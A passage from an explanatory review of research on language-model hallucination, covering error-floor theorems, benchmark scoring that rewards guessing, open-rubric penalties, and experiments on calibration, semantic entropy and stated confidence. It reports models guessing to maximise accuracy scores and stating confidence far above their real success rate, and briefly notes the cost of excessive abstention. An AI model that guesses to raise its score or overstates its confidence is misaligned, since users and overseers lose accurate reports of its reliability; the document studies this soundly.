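So the theorem constrains only pretrained models. It remains true after post-training, but nothing then keeps δ small, because post-training rewards good answers instead of accurate prediction of text. GPT-4's calibration got worse at that stage. OpenAI's preprint states that hallucinations are inevitable only for "base models", those with only pretraining. Its counterexample is a system that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and abstains on everything else. Kalai and Vempala, despite their title, also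 warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

Such a model gives up calibration in the sense of agreement with its training text, but the percentages it states to a user could still be accurate. It does have to distinguish questions it has seen answered from those it hasn't, and the theorem gives no method for training a model to do that. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training has not removed more hallucinations partly because of how tests are scored.

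### Errors from poor models

Theorem 1 also covers errors that have nothing to do with rare facts, because a classifier can fail when the model behind it is badly suited to the task.

Trigram models, which were standard in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from only the two words before it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two sentences that begin "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The first should end in "her mind" and the second in "his mind". A trigram model must treat them identically because it uses only the words "out of" to predict the next word. If the two sentences are equally common, it gets at least half of the endings wrong, however much text it has learned from.

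Modern models have a similar problem with counting letters. When OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time, but the right answer is 1. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right. If the two models had similar training data, as the preprint assumes, missing facts cannot explain the difference.

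Invented citations are harder to explain. Authors want people to notice their work, so a book or article usually appears in several places, such as a personal web page, a publication index and other people's reference lists. The once-seen rate, and therefore the floor, should be low, yet chatbots became notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles alongside everything else they have to learn. If so, a database of titles would help even if it were compiled entirely from the training text. The capacity explanation seems plausible, but it was proposed after the fact, and neither paper tests it.

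The preprint lists other causes of error. Models repeat falsehoods from their training text. They can wrongly answer questions unlike those they have seen, such as whether a pound of feathers is lighter than a pound of lead. Some questions, such as what an encrypted message says, take too much computation to answer.

### What the data models leave out

The 20% in the birthday example is an illustration. Neither paper measures the once-seen rate for birthdays, or for any other kind of fact, in a real model's training text. The rate also depends on how developers prepare that text. They usually try to remove duplicates, which leaves some repeated facts appearing only once.

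Several simplifications probably make the floors too low. The proofs assume error-free training text and an ideal learner that perfectly remembers anything it has seen once, whereas a real network may need several repetitions. Theorem 3 also assumes that each answer can be written in only one way and that users ask the same mix of questions as the training text contains. People who mostly ask a chatbot about obscure relatives will see more errors than the formula suggests.

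Other simplifications work in the opposite direction. Kalai and Vempala assume that after training, all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true, or at least that none is much more likely than the others. Many real facts are easier to guess than this assumption implies. As they note, some people eat the same lunch every day, and a model that learns such habits will hallucinate less about lunches. Their proof also assumes that documents are independent samples from an unchanging world and that each contains at most one fact.

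These gaps don't undermine the basic argument, which assumes only that some facts are hard to infer and that the model imitates how often people state them. But they make the once-seen rate a poor way to predict a particular chatbot's error rate.

### A test with films and biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by building training data to suit the theory. PNAS published the paper in February 2026, and Kalai and Vempala reviewed it.

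Miao and Kearns's simplest experiments used bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it. Each training example was a fact from the film database IMDb, made up of an actor, a co-star, and the film's title, director, genre and year. Miao and Kearns varied how often facts were repeated, drew 10,000 training examples for each model, and had the trained model generate 10,000 statements. They counted a statement as a hallucination if it was not in their set of true facts.

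As the once-seen rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This supports the theory's prediction that the two rise together more than it supports the predicted values. For a perfectly calibrated model, the bound would be close to 100% at a once-seen rate of 100%. But miscalibration also rose with the once-seen rate, which lowers the bound. Miao and Kearns chose not to test the bound strictly because the strength of the relationship varied with the model's type and size and with the data.

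Bigram models are also poor models in the sense described above. After a director's name, a bigram model can give the genre of one of that director's films and then the year of another director's film. Some of its errors must come from this short memory. Miao and Kearns report that models with longer memories hallucinated less but showed the same pattern.

They then asked whether deliberately making a model less calibrated would reduce its hallucinations, as the bound allows. They fine-tuned four small language models on 10,000 invented biographies, each with a name, birth date, home town, college, subject, job and employer. In one experiment with T5-Small, 27.65% of the training examples were facts seen only once. After two-thirds of the training, they picked 5% of the examples and repeated each ten times. The hallucination rate then fell by roughly 40%.

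The best time for repetition depended on the model. Late repetition helped the two T5 models but increased hallucination in the two versions of GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-2 benefited only from repetition at the start of training, by 8–10%. The 40% figure is therefore a best case from a kind of model that most of today's chatbots don't use.

The method also doesn't teach a model to say "I don't know". It makes the model overconfident about the repeated facts. When the model writes freely, it therefore writes about those facts more often and about facts it barely knows less often, which lowers its error rate. When Miao and Kearns asked T5-Small for particular details, such as a person's birthday, its accuracy stayed near the level it had reached before the repetition, while a model trained normally kept improving slowly. They warn that a model trained this way may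 keep bringing up the repeated facts.

### Avoiding falsehoods without losing breadth

A model that returns to the same few facts has lost some of its range, and there is theoretical work on this loss too. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether a model can avoid all false output and still be able to produce every valid statement. Either is easy alone, since a model that only writes "I am a language model" makes no errors, and a model that can write any text can produce every valid statement.

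In this setting, the valid statements form an unknown infinite set from a known list of candidates. The model sees random examples of valid statements. As it sees more, it should eventually be able to produce every valid statement it has not seen and nothing else.

No strategy succeeds in every case, even in a small example where the statements are the whole numbers and either all of them are valid or all but one. A cautious model could leave out the smallest number it has not yet seen. If 7 is the invalid one, the model will eventually leave out only 7. But if every number is valid, the smallest unseen number keeps changing, and the model always leaves out a valid one. A model that never leaves anything out wrongly includes 7 when 7 is invalid.

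Kalavasis and colleagues proved that the same conflict arises for most interesting lists of candidates and affects every model that writes one token at a time. A program can check whether such a model could output any given statement. If the model produced exactly the valid statements, comparing its outputs with the candidates would reveal which candidate was right. But work on language learning from the 1960s to the 1980s had already shown that, for most such lists, examples of valid statements are not enough to identify the right one.

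Unlike the minimum error rates for birthdays, this result does not assume that the model is calibrated. It also gives no error rate, and the loss of breadth can be tiny, as in the example, where the cautious model leaves out one number among infinitely many. Kalavasis and colleagues cite later work by Kleinberg and Wei, who designed a method that eventually stops producing false statements and still covers a substantial fraction of the valid ones.

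How much the lost breadth matters depends on the subject. A guess at an unseen birthday is right about one time in 365, so a model that abstains gives up almost nothing. The loss is more serious when a model can use patterns to produce something new and correct, such as an original sentence or a working program.

The conflict disappears if the model also sees examples labelled as invalid. In the example with numbers, learning that 7 is invalid resolves the uncertainty. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that with both kinds of examples, a model can achieve full breadth without falsehoods for any list of candidates, and they take this as support for human feedback in post-training. Raters supply such examples when they mark an answer as wrong. But the guarantee holds only as the number of labelled examples grows without limit.

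## How scoring rewards guessing

OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can abstain. It attributes chatbots' frequent guessing to developers ranking models by accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. On this measure, a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know".

### Why a guess always pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average. Abstaining earns 0, so guessing gives a higher average score whenever p is above zero.

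Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's best guess always has some chance of being accepted. They assume that the number of possible answers is finite and that the grader accepts at least one of them. Each answer's chance of being accepted must then add up to a total of at least 1, so the chances cannot all be zero. Abstaining is therefore never the model's best policy on such a test, however unsure it is.

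A model that guesses 10,000 birthdays it doesn't know will get about 27 right and 9,973 wrong, but it will still rank above a model that abstained on all of them. On a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guessing scores 25% on average. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, according to OpenAI's preprint, because guessing can still raise its score whenever the search finds nothing.

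### The threshold with a penalty

Now suppose that a wrong answer loses L points. Answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero when p(1 + L) > L. The model should therefore answer only if p is greater than

t = L/(1 + L).

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces this rule, the confidence threshold, to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it.

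With L = 3, the threshold is 3/4. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so it should abstain. At 80%, answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Average score for answering at 60% | Average score for answering at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
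| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

(OpenAI's preprint pairs a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2, which is a slip.)

The p in the formula is the model's actual chance of being right. A model that estimates its chance at 80% when it is 60% will answer, and lose 0.6 points per question on average. Overconfidence therefore lowers a model's score when wrong answers are penalized, but never under plain accuracy.

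An examiner can get the same effect as penalizing wrong answers by rewarding abstention. For example, a right answer could earn 1 point, abstaining 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 turns these into 1, 0 and −3, so the best policy is the same as with L = 3. OpenAI's preprint lists human exams that use or have used one of these two schemes, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE.

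### Ten benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of test problems, and a leaderboard ranks models by their results. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards. Nine of them mark each answer, or each part of it, as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (repairing software) and Humanity's Last Exam.

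The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. The model is instructed to give 3 or 4 to replies that do not help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to fair replies that may contain factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an invented answer.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, chosen for their popularity. Abstention is also hardly relevant to some of them. IFEval, for example, asks for things like a summary of at least 300 words without commas, and a model that can't do this isn't missing a fact that it could admit to not knowing. HELM, the project behind one of the leaderboards, also runs a bias test on which "I don't know" is often the right answer, but that test is not on its main leaderboard. Other benchmarks penalise errors. Kalai and colleagues reply that such tests have little influence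 while the best-known scores reward guessing.

### SimpleQA

Their own figures come from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024 and described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). Human trainers wrote questions with a single answer that would not change over time, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A second trainer answered each question independently, and the team kept the question only if the two answers matched.

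For each question, the trainers also checked four answers from OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept the question only if at least one answer was wrong. SimpleQA is therefore hard by design, and a model's error rate on it will usually be much higher than in everyday use. After a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the set was faulty. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a corrected version, also criticises the original for drawing on a narrow range of sources. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions.

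A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer followed by "but I am not totally sure" still counts as incorrect.

The first SimpleQA results showed how scoring by accuracy favours guessing. GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong. GPT-4o has the higher accuracy, but with a penalty of one point per error it would score −22.6 per hundred questions, against −7.2 for Claude. Wei and colleagues suggested this kind of penalty, and noted that none of the eight models they tested would have scored above zero with a penalty of nine points per error (L = 9). Developers still often report plain accuracy on SimpleQA.

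Kalai and colleagues make the same point with GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini. On the plain questions, o4-mini had higher accuracy but made nearly four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini would score higher if each error lost more than about a twelfth of a point.

When the prompt stated the scoring rule and told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% of questions correctly and o4-mini 20.2%, a small but statistically significant difference. GPT-5-mini had scored lower than o4-mini without these instructions because it abstained more, not because it knew less.

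### Open rubrics

Researchers who penalise errors have usually done so when adding up the scores, without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the rule in the question. They call a question "open rubric" if it makes clear how the grader will score errors and abstentions, and "closed rubric" if it doesn't. An open-rubric question might end by telling the model that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer, so it should abstain if its chance of being right is below 75%.

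If the penalty is hidden, a developer has to choose one level of caution, and a model that does well with L = 1 may do badly with L = 9. If the question states the penalty, a single model can in principle do best at every penalty by adjusting how often it abstains. OpenAI's preprint calls this ability behavioural calibration. Researchers can test for it by comparing right and wrong answers at different thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

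*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) used this idea earlier, in prompts that state the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. Kalai and colleagues add the proposal to apply it to established benchmarks, so that the scores developers already compete on would stop rewarding unwarranted guesses.

### An experiment with four leading models

To see whether open rubrics would change what developers find worthwhile, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all of SimpleQA in February 2026. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those it gave after a simple consistency check, in which the model answered the question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, the system returned the first answer, and otherwise it returned "I don't know".

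The table gives the average points per question, first without the check and then with it.

| Model | Plain question, L = 0 | Plain question, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
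| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

For the plain questions, subtracting the score at L = 1 from the score at L = 0 gives the share of wrong answers. The check cut GPT-5's errors from about 44% to 14%, and Gemini's from 28% to 9%. But it lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the rule was stated, the check raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero.

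The result at zero penalty is less impressive than it looks, because the gain of one or two points comes from a step in which the model picks the better of its two answers. Kalai and colleagues used this step in place of the consistency check because the instructions there forbid abstaining. At L = 1, the check already helps on the plain questions, so most of the change in incentive comes from penalising errors at all. Stating the penalty has a separate benefit, since every model scored higher at L = 1 when it was told the rule, with or without the check.

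With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than a program that answered "I don't know" to every question. A negative score at L = 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right, even though the instructions told it to answer only when more than 75% confident. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

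### Do models follow a stated rule?

In other experiments, models responded even less to penalties. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash with penalties of up to 100 points for an error. With a 100-point penalty, an answer is worthwhile only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. The models almost never abstained, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where they were often wrong. Telling them to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

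Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) report in *Honesty over Accuracy* that 11 leading models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, and were wrong on more than 10%.

It isn't clear why the models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment responded more strongly. Their instructions stated the threshold, whereas the other two teams stated a penalty and the model had to work out the threshold from it. But Kalai and colleagues also tried a penalty wording in a small test and saw similar performance. The type of question may matter more. SimpleQA asks for facts that a model either recalls or doesn't, while many of the other questions require reasoning, which tends to produce an answer whether or not it is sound.

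Moon tested Kalai and colleagues' wording on 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Moon then added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain", and abstention rose to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% slightly reduced abstention, by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

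The small models were therefore responding to the option to abstain, not to the threshold. They did little better when Moon showed them one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was right, and asked whether to give it. Even permission to abstain with no threshold had more effect than changing the threshold. Eight other open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, also barely adjusted their abstention to the threshold when given the "I abstain" line, although one scored well above zero under the original wording.

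Moon did not test leading commercial models, so these results don't contradict the rise in abstention that Kalai and colleagues saw. But they mean that a high abstention rate under an open rubric is not evidence that a model is following the rule. Testing for that also requires checking whether the model's decisions change with the threshold and whether it abstains on the questions it would get wrong.

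### From incentive to cause

The proof about guessing describes what a model would do if it maximised its test score, but not how much real guessing comes from that incentive. Pretrained models invent birthdays before they appear on any leaderboard, so leaderboards can at most help explain why developers have not trained them to stop. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

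Benchmarks influence models through developers' decisions, and Ravikumar distinguishes three of these. Developers sometimes train on a benchmark's questions, where a reply without the right answer earns nothing. They use scores to choose which model to release. They also decide how a finished product should behave, for example in medicine or law, where errors do more harm. Ravikumar argues that better benchmarks would affect which model developers choose, but would affect training only when developers train on the benchmark's questions. He considers benchmark reform necessary but not sufficient.

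Developers seem to have considerable freedom to choose how often their models abstain, even under the present scoring. In Wei and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o declined to answer 1% of the questions and Claude 3 Haiku declined 75%, although OpenAI and Anthropic were competing on much the same leaderboards. OpenAI followed o4-mini with GPT-5-mini, which abstains far more often. Models that abstain this readily would be hard to explain if accuracy scores dictated behaviour. Accuracy scores may still have made developers more reluctant to encourage abstention, but these comparisons can't show by how much, because the models differ in many other ways.

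A better test is to change only the scoring. Mohamadi and colleagues changed only the reward used in training and found that a higher penalty for errors produced more abstention. This is good evidence that rewards can cause or prevent guessing, but weaker evidence about leaderboards, which affect training only indirectly.

### Who sets the threshold?

People who ask a chatbot a question rarely say how bad a wrong answer would be. Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics have the advantage of being closer to this ordinary use. A model could follow every stated threshold and still guess too much when nobody states one.

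Someone then has to choose the level of caution. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't quantify the differences. According to the preprint, the choice hardly matters for a benchmark, and the thresholds could even be random as long as the questions include them. That is reasonable for a test of whether a model can adjust its caution, but it doesn't help a company decide how often its chatbot should say "I don't know" to someone who hasn't mentioned the stakes.

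Too much caution is also a problem. Kate Soule, who works on IBM's Granite models, calls for evaluations that help developers find a point between constant guessing and constant abstention, according to the company's news site, IBM Think. She expects models will still need outside tools to catch unsupported statements. Whether users would accept more abstention is a separate question.

The three-way split into right, wrong and "I don't know" is also crude. It treats a date that is off by a day the same as one that is off by a century, and it has no category for a useful but partly correct answer, such as a biography with twenty true statements and one false one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe the split as deliberately simple.

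Three of the *Nature* article's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, declares no competing interests. The article puts much of the blame for hallucination on the whole field's benchmarks, which is convenient for a company whose products hallucinate. These ties to OpenAI don't affect the proof, which anyone can check, and the team has published its code. They matter more when judging how far the benchmarks explain what OpenAI and its competitors chose to train, a part of the argument that hasn't been measured.

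Better scoring also doesn't give a model a usable estimate of p, its probability of being right, and the threshold doesn't help without one. OpenAI argues that this estimate can be easier to produce than the answer itself. Asked a question in Māori, a small model with no knowledge of the language can respond that it doesn't know Māori, whereas a model with a little knowledge has to judge how reliable that knowledge is.

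## Experiments on whether models know what they know

A model's estimates of its chance of being right can be too high or too low, which is a failure of calibration. They can also be as high for wrong answers as for right ones, which is worse because rescaling the estimates doesn't help.

Researchers usually use AUROC to measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a model gives 99% confidence for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one. If many of its answers are wrong, it is badly calibrated, but its AUROC is 1, and abstaining below 98.5% would remove every error. Another model gives 70% for every answer and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated,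 but its AUROC is 0.5, and its confidence doesn't help in choosing which questions to leave unanswered.

### Asking a model to mark its own answers

Early results were discouraging. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested T5, BART and GPT-2 and found that the probabilities these models assigned to their answers were a poor guide to how often the answers were right.

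Two years later, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported much better results from Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model was well calibrated. Calibration generally improved with model size.

Accuracy and calibration depended heavily on the format of the question. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both, because the model chose that option too rarely. Showing it 20 worked examples first did not help. This is a bad sign for abstention, which also requires a model to reject every specific answer.

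Most questions come without answer options, so Kadavath and colleagues had the model write an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true or false. P(True) is the probability the model gave to "true". It was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50% without examples, but became reasonably accurate when the prompt included 20 examples of answers marked true or false. Across trivia, story completion, arithmetic, school mathematics and programming, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general.

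Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, although less for long answers. Models of every size were better at grading answers from smaller models, which suggests that a capable model's mistakes are harder to spot, even for that model.

A second measure, P(IK), is the probability that "I know" the answer, estimated before the model has written one. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers from the model to each of many trivia questions, then trained it to predict, from the question alone, what share of those answers were right. They then tested it on other kinds of question. The table gives the AUROC for the largest model.

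| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python programming | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Training on trivia helped the model predict whether it would answer correctly in other subjects, but much less than training on those subjects did. Calibration transferred even less well. On story completion, the model trained on trivia gave nearly every item a low P(IK), its estimated probability that it knows the answer.

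P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for anyone, rather than what the model itself knows. Kadavath and colleagues checked this with two models of similar ability but different training text. Each predicted its own successes slightly better than the other's. A high P(IK) also doesn't always imply knowledge, because a guess can be likely to be right. A program that picks a number from 1 to 100 at random will name a composite number about three times in four.

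### What post-training does to confidence

These were almost all pretrained models, but chatbots also go through post-training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the two stages on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Before post-training, GPT-4's confidence in each option closely matched how often that option was right, but afterwards the match was much worse. OpenAI also found that the two versions were about equally accurate on multiple-choice exam questions, so post-training seems to have made the model's confidence less reliable without removing its knowledge.

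The likely reason is that post-training, unlike pretraining, doesn't reward a model for matching its probabilities to real frequencies. If one answer earns more reward than the alternatives, training raises its probability, even when it is right only 60% of the time. A reward that favours confident wording makes this worse.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports this explanation by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B. It measures calibration over the meanings of answers, so different wordings of the same answer count together. The pretrained version was well calibrated, and a version fine-tuned on example answers was somewhat less so. A third version, trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was significantly miscalibrated.

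Kadavath and colleagues found that one of Anthropic's models looked badly overconfident after post-training, but raising its temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three different tests. A higher temperature flattens a model's probabilities. On a true-or-false question, a temperature of 2.5 lowers a confidence of 99% to 86% and one of 90% to 71%.

Researchers can also use a pretrained model to correct another model's confidence. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports using one as a reference to cut the average gap between GPT-4o's confidence and its accuracy from 21.2% to 7.0%, without needing answers marked right or wrong.

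Post-training seems to distort the scale of a model's confidence more than it destroys the information about which answers are right. But changing the temperature doesn't change how true-or-false answers rank by confidence. An answer with 99% confidence still ranks above one with 90%, so if wrong answers had higher confidence than right ones before the change, they still do afterward.

### Semantic entropy

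Another way to find out whether a model is guessing is to ask it the same question several times and compare the answers. This is difficult because a model can word the same answer in many ways. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning.

Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues of OATML published in 2024, deals with this in three steps. First, the model answers the question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. Second, another language model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. Third, a formula measures how spread out the groups are:

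semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of the ten answers that fall in a group, and the sum runs over all groups. (A fuller version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but the simple count works about as well.)

Suppose six of the ten answers about the imaginary museum give the correct opening date, 12 May 1931, in various wordings, three give 3 June 1931 and one gives 1 May 1930. The groups' shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, for a total of 0.90. The table compares this with other possible results.

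| Ten answers | Groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different dates | 10 | 2.30 |
| Six for 12 May 1931, three for 3 June 1931, one for 1 May 1930 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Ten for 12 May 1931 (right) | 1 | 0 |
| Ten for 3 June 1931 (wrong) | 1 | 0 |

If no two answers had the same wording, the entropy of the exact strings would be 2.30 in every row. The entropies in the first and third rows differ because the answers are grouped by meaning.

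OATML tested semantic entropy on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. It predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. A classifier trained on marked answers to predict errors from the model's internal state also scored 0.69, and it did worse on questions unlike those it was trained on.

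For longer text, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 factual claims. They generated questions that each claim would answer, then checked whether new answers agreed with the original claim. This method also detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

OATML concludes that models are better at telling what they don't know than Kadavath's team argued, but "they just don't know they know what they don't know". That is, the variation in a model's answers contains information about what the model doesn't know that it doesn't report when asked directly.

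### Errors that a model repeats

When a model always repeats the same wrong answer, semantic entropy can't distinguish it from a right one, as the last two rows of the table show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues note in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) that such errors can escape any method that relies on agreement between answers.

P(True) has a related problem, because the model that marks the answer has learned from the same text as the model that wrote it. A classifier trained on marked answers could in principle do better by learning which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. But if many websites have copied a false date, a model learns it the same way it learns true dates, and its computation may contain nothing that distinguishes them.

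How well sampling can work depends heavily on how common repeated errors are. OATML argues that confabulations must be a large share of the errors in its tests, because semantic entropy beat the trained classifier even though the classifier could in principle detect repeated errors as well as confabulations. That argument is reasonable for models from 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't give a percentage. Repeated errors will also make up a growing share of the remaining errors as training removes guesses.

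The method can also flag correct answers as confabulations. When OATML asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put these correct answers into separate groups and flagged a confabulation.

### Confidence in words and percentages

Chatbot users see whatever confidence the model states, but they don't see its token probabilities and rarely ask the same question ten times. Researchers can measure stated confidence even in commercial models whose internal workings are secret.

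*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) measured how well 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could state the probability that their answers were right. The 200 questions, each with four options, covered spatial puzzles, precise calculation, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

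They used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% scores 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. At the other end, five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing at 25%, and the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models did not always do better than older ones.

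On the unknowable questions, the stronger models mostly gave 25%, as they should for a guess, though they were right more often than that. This is evidence that good models can report ignorance when a question is plainly unanswerable and the prompt asks for a probability, but it is weaker evidence about questions that look answerable. As Terven and colleagues point out, the Brier score mixes calibration with the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, so the ranking doesn't reflect calibration alone.

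Other measurements from 2026 are less encouraging. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies on questions that require finding evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. In the harder condition, where the evidence was buried, it stated less than 90% confidence for only five of its 123 answers. Four of those five were wrong, so low confidence was informative but too rare to catch most errors. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident in the harder one. Across all the models, 72% of the 167 wrong answers in the harder condition came with a stated confidence above 80%.

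The gap between a model's confidence and its success rate can be much larger on harder tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis and asked for its chance of resolving each. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351 (lower is better), whereas stating 10.3% for every conjecture would have scored about 0.09. Its ranking of the conjectures still contained some information, since those it resolved tended to be ones to which it had given a high probability.

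*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models make predictions that agree better with their stated confidence than the previous generation did. However, this only measures consistency between two of a model's own outputs, and a consistent model can still be overconfident.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidence failed a validity test in all seven leading models examined, and that the spread of a model's token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than its stated confidence does. These findings are hard to reconcile with the best scores on ConfidenceBench. The questions may explain part of the difference, because a model that is guessing on a four-option test has an obvious number to state, 25%.

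Stated confidence may be a weak guide to accuracy because models compute it separately. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that Miao and Ungar found one signal in a model's internal activity for whether an answer is likely to be right and another for the confidence the model will state. The two signals were geometrically unrelated, so a change in one need not affect the other.

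### Features for known and unknown names

As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these activations, such as whether the model's coming answer will be right. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it to produce the answer. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

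In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested Google's open Gemma 2 models with roughly 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong, and left out the cases in between.

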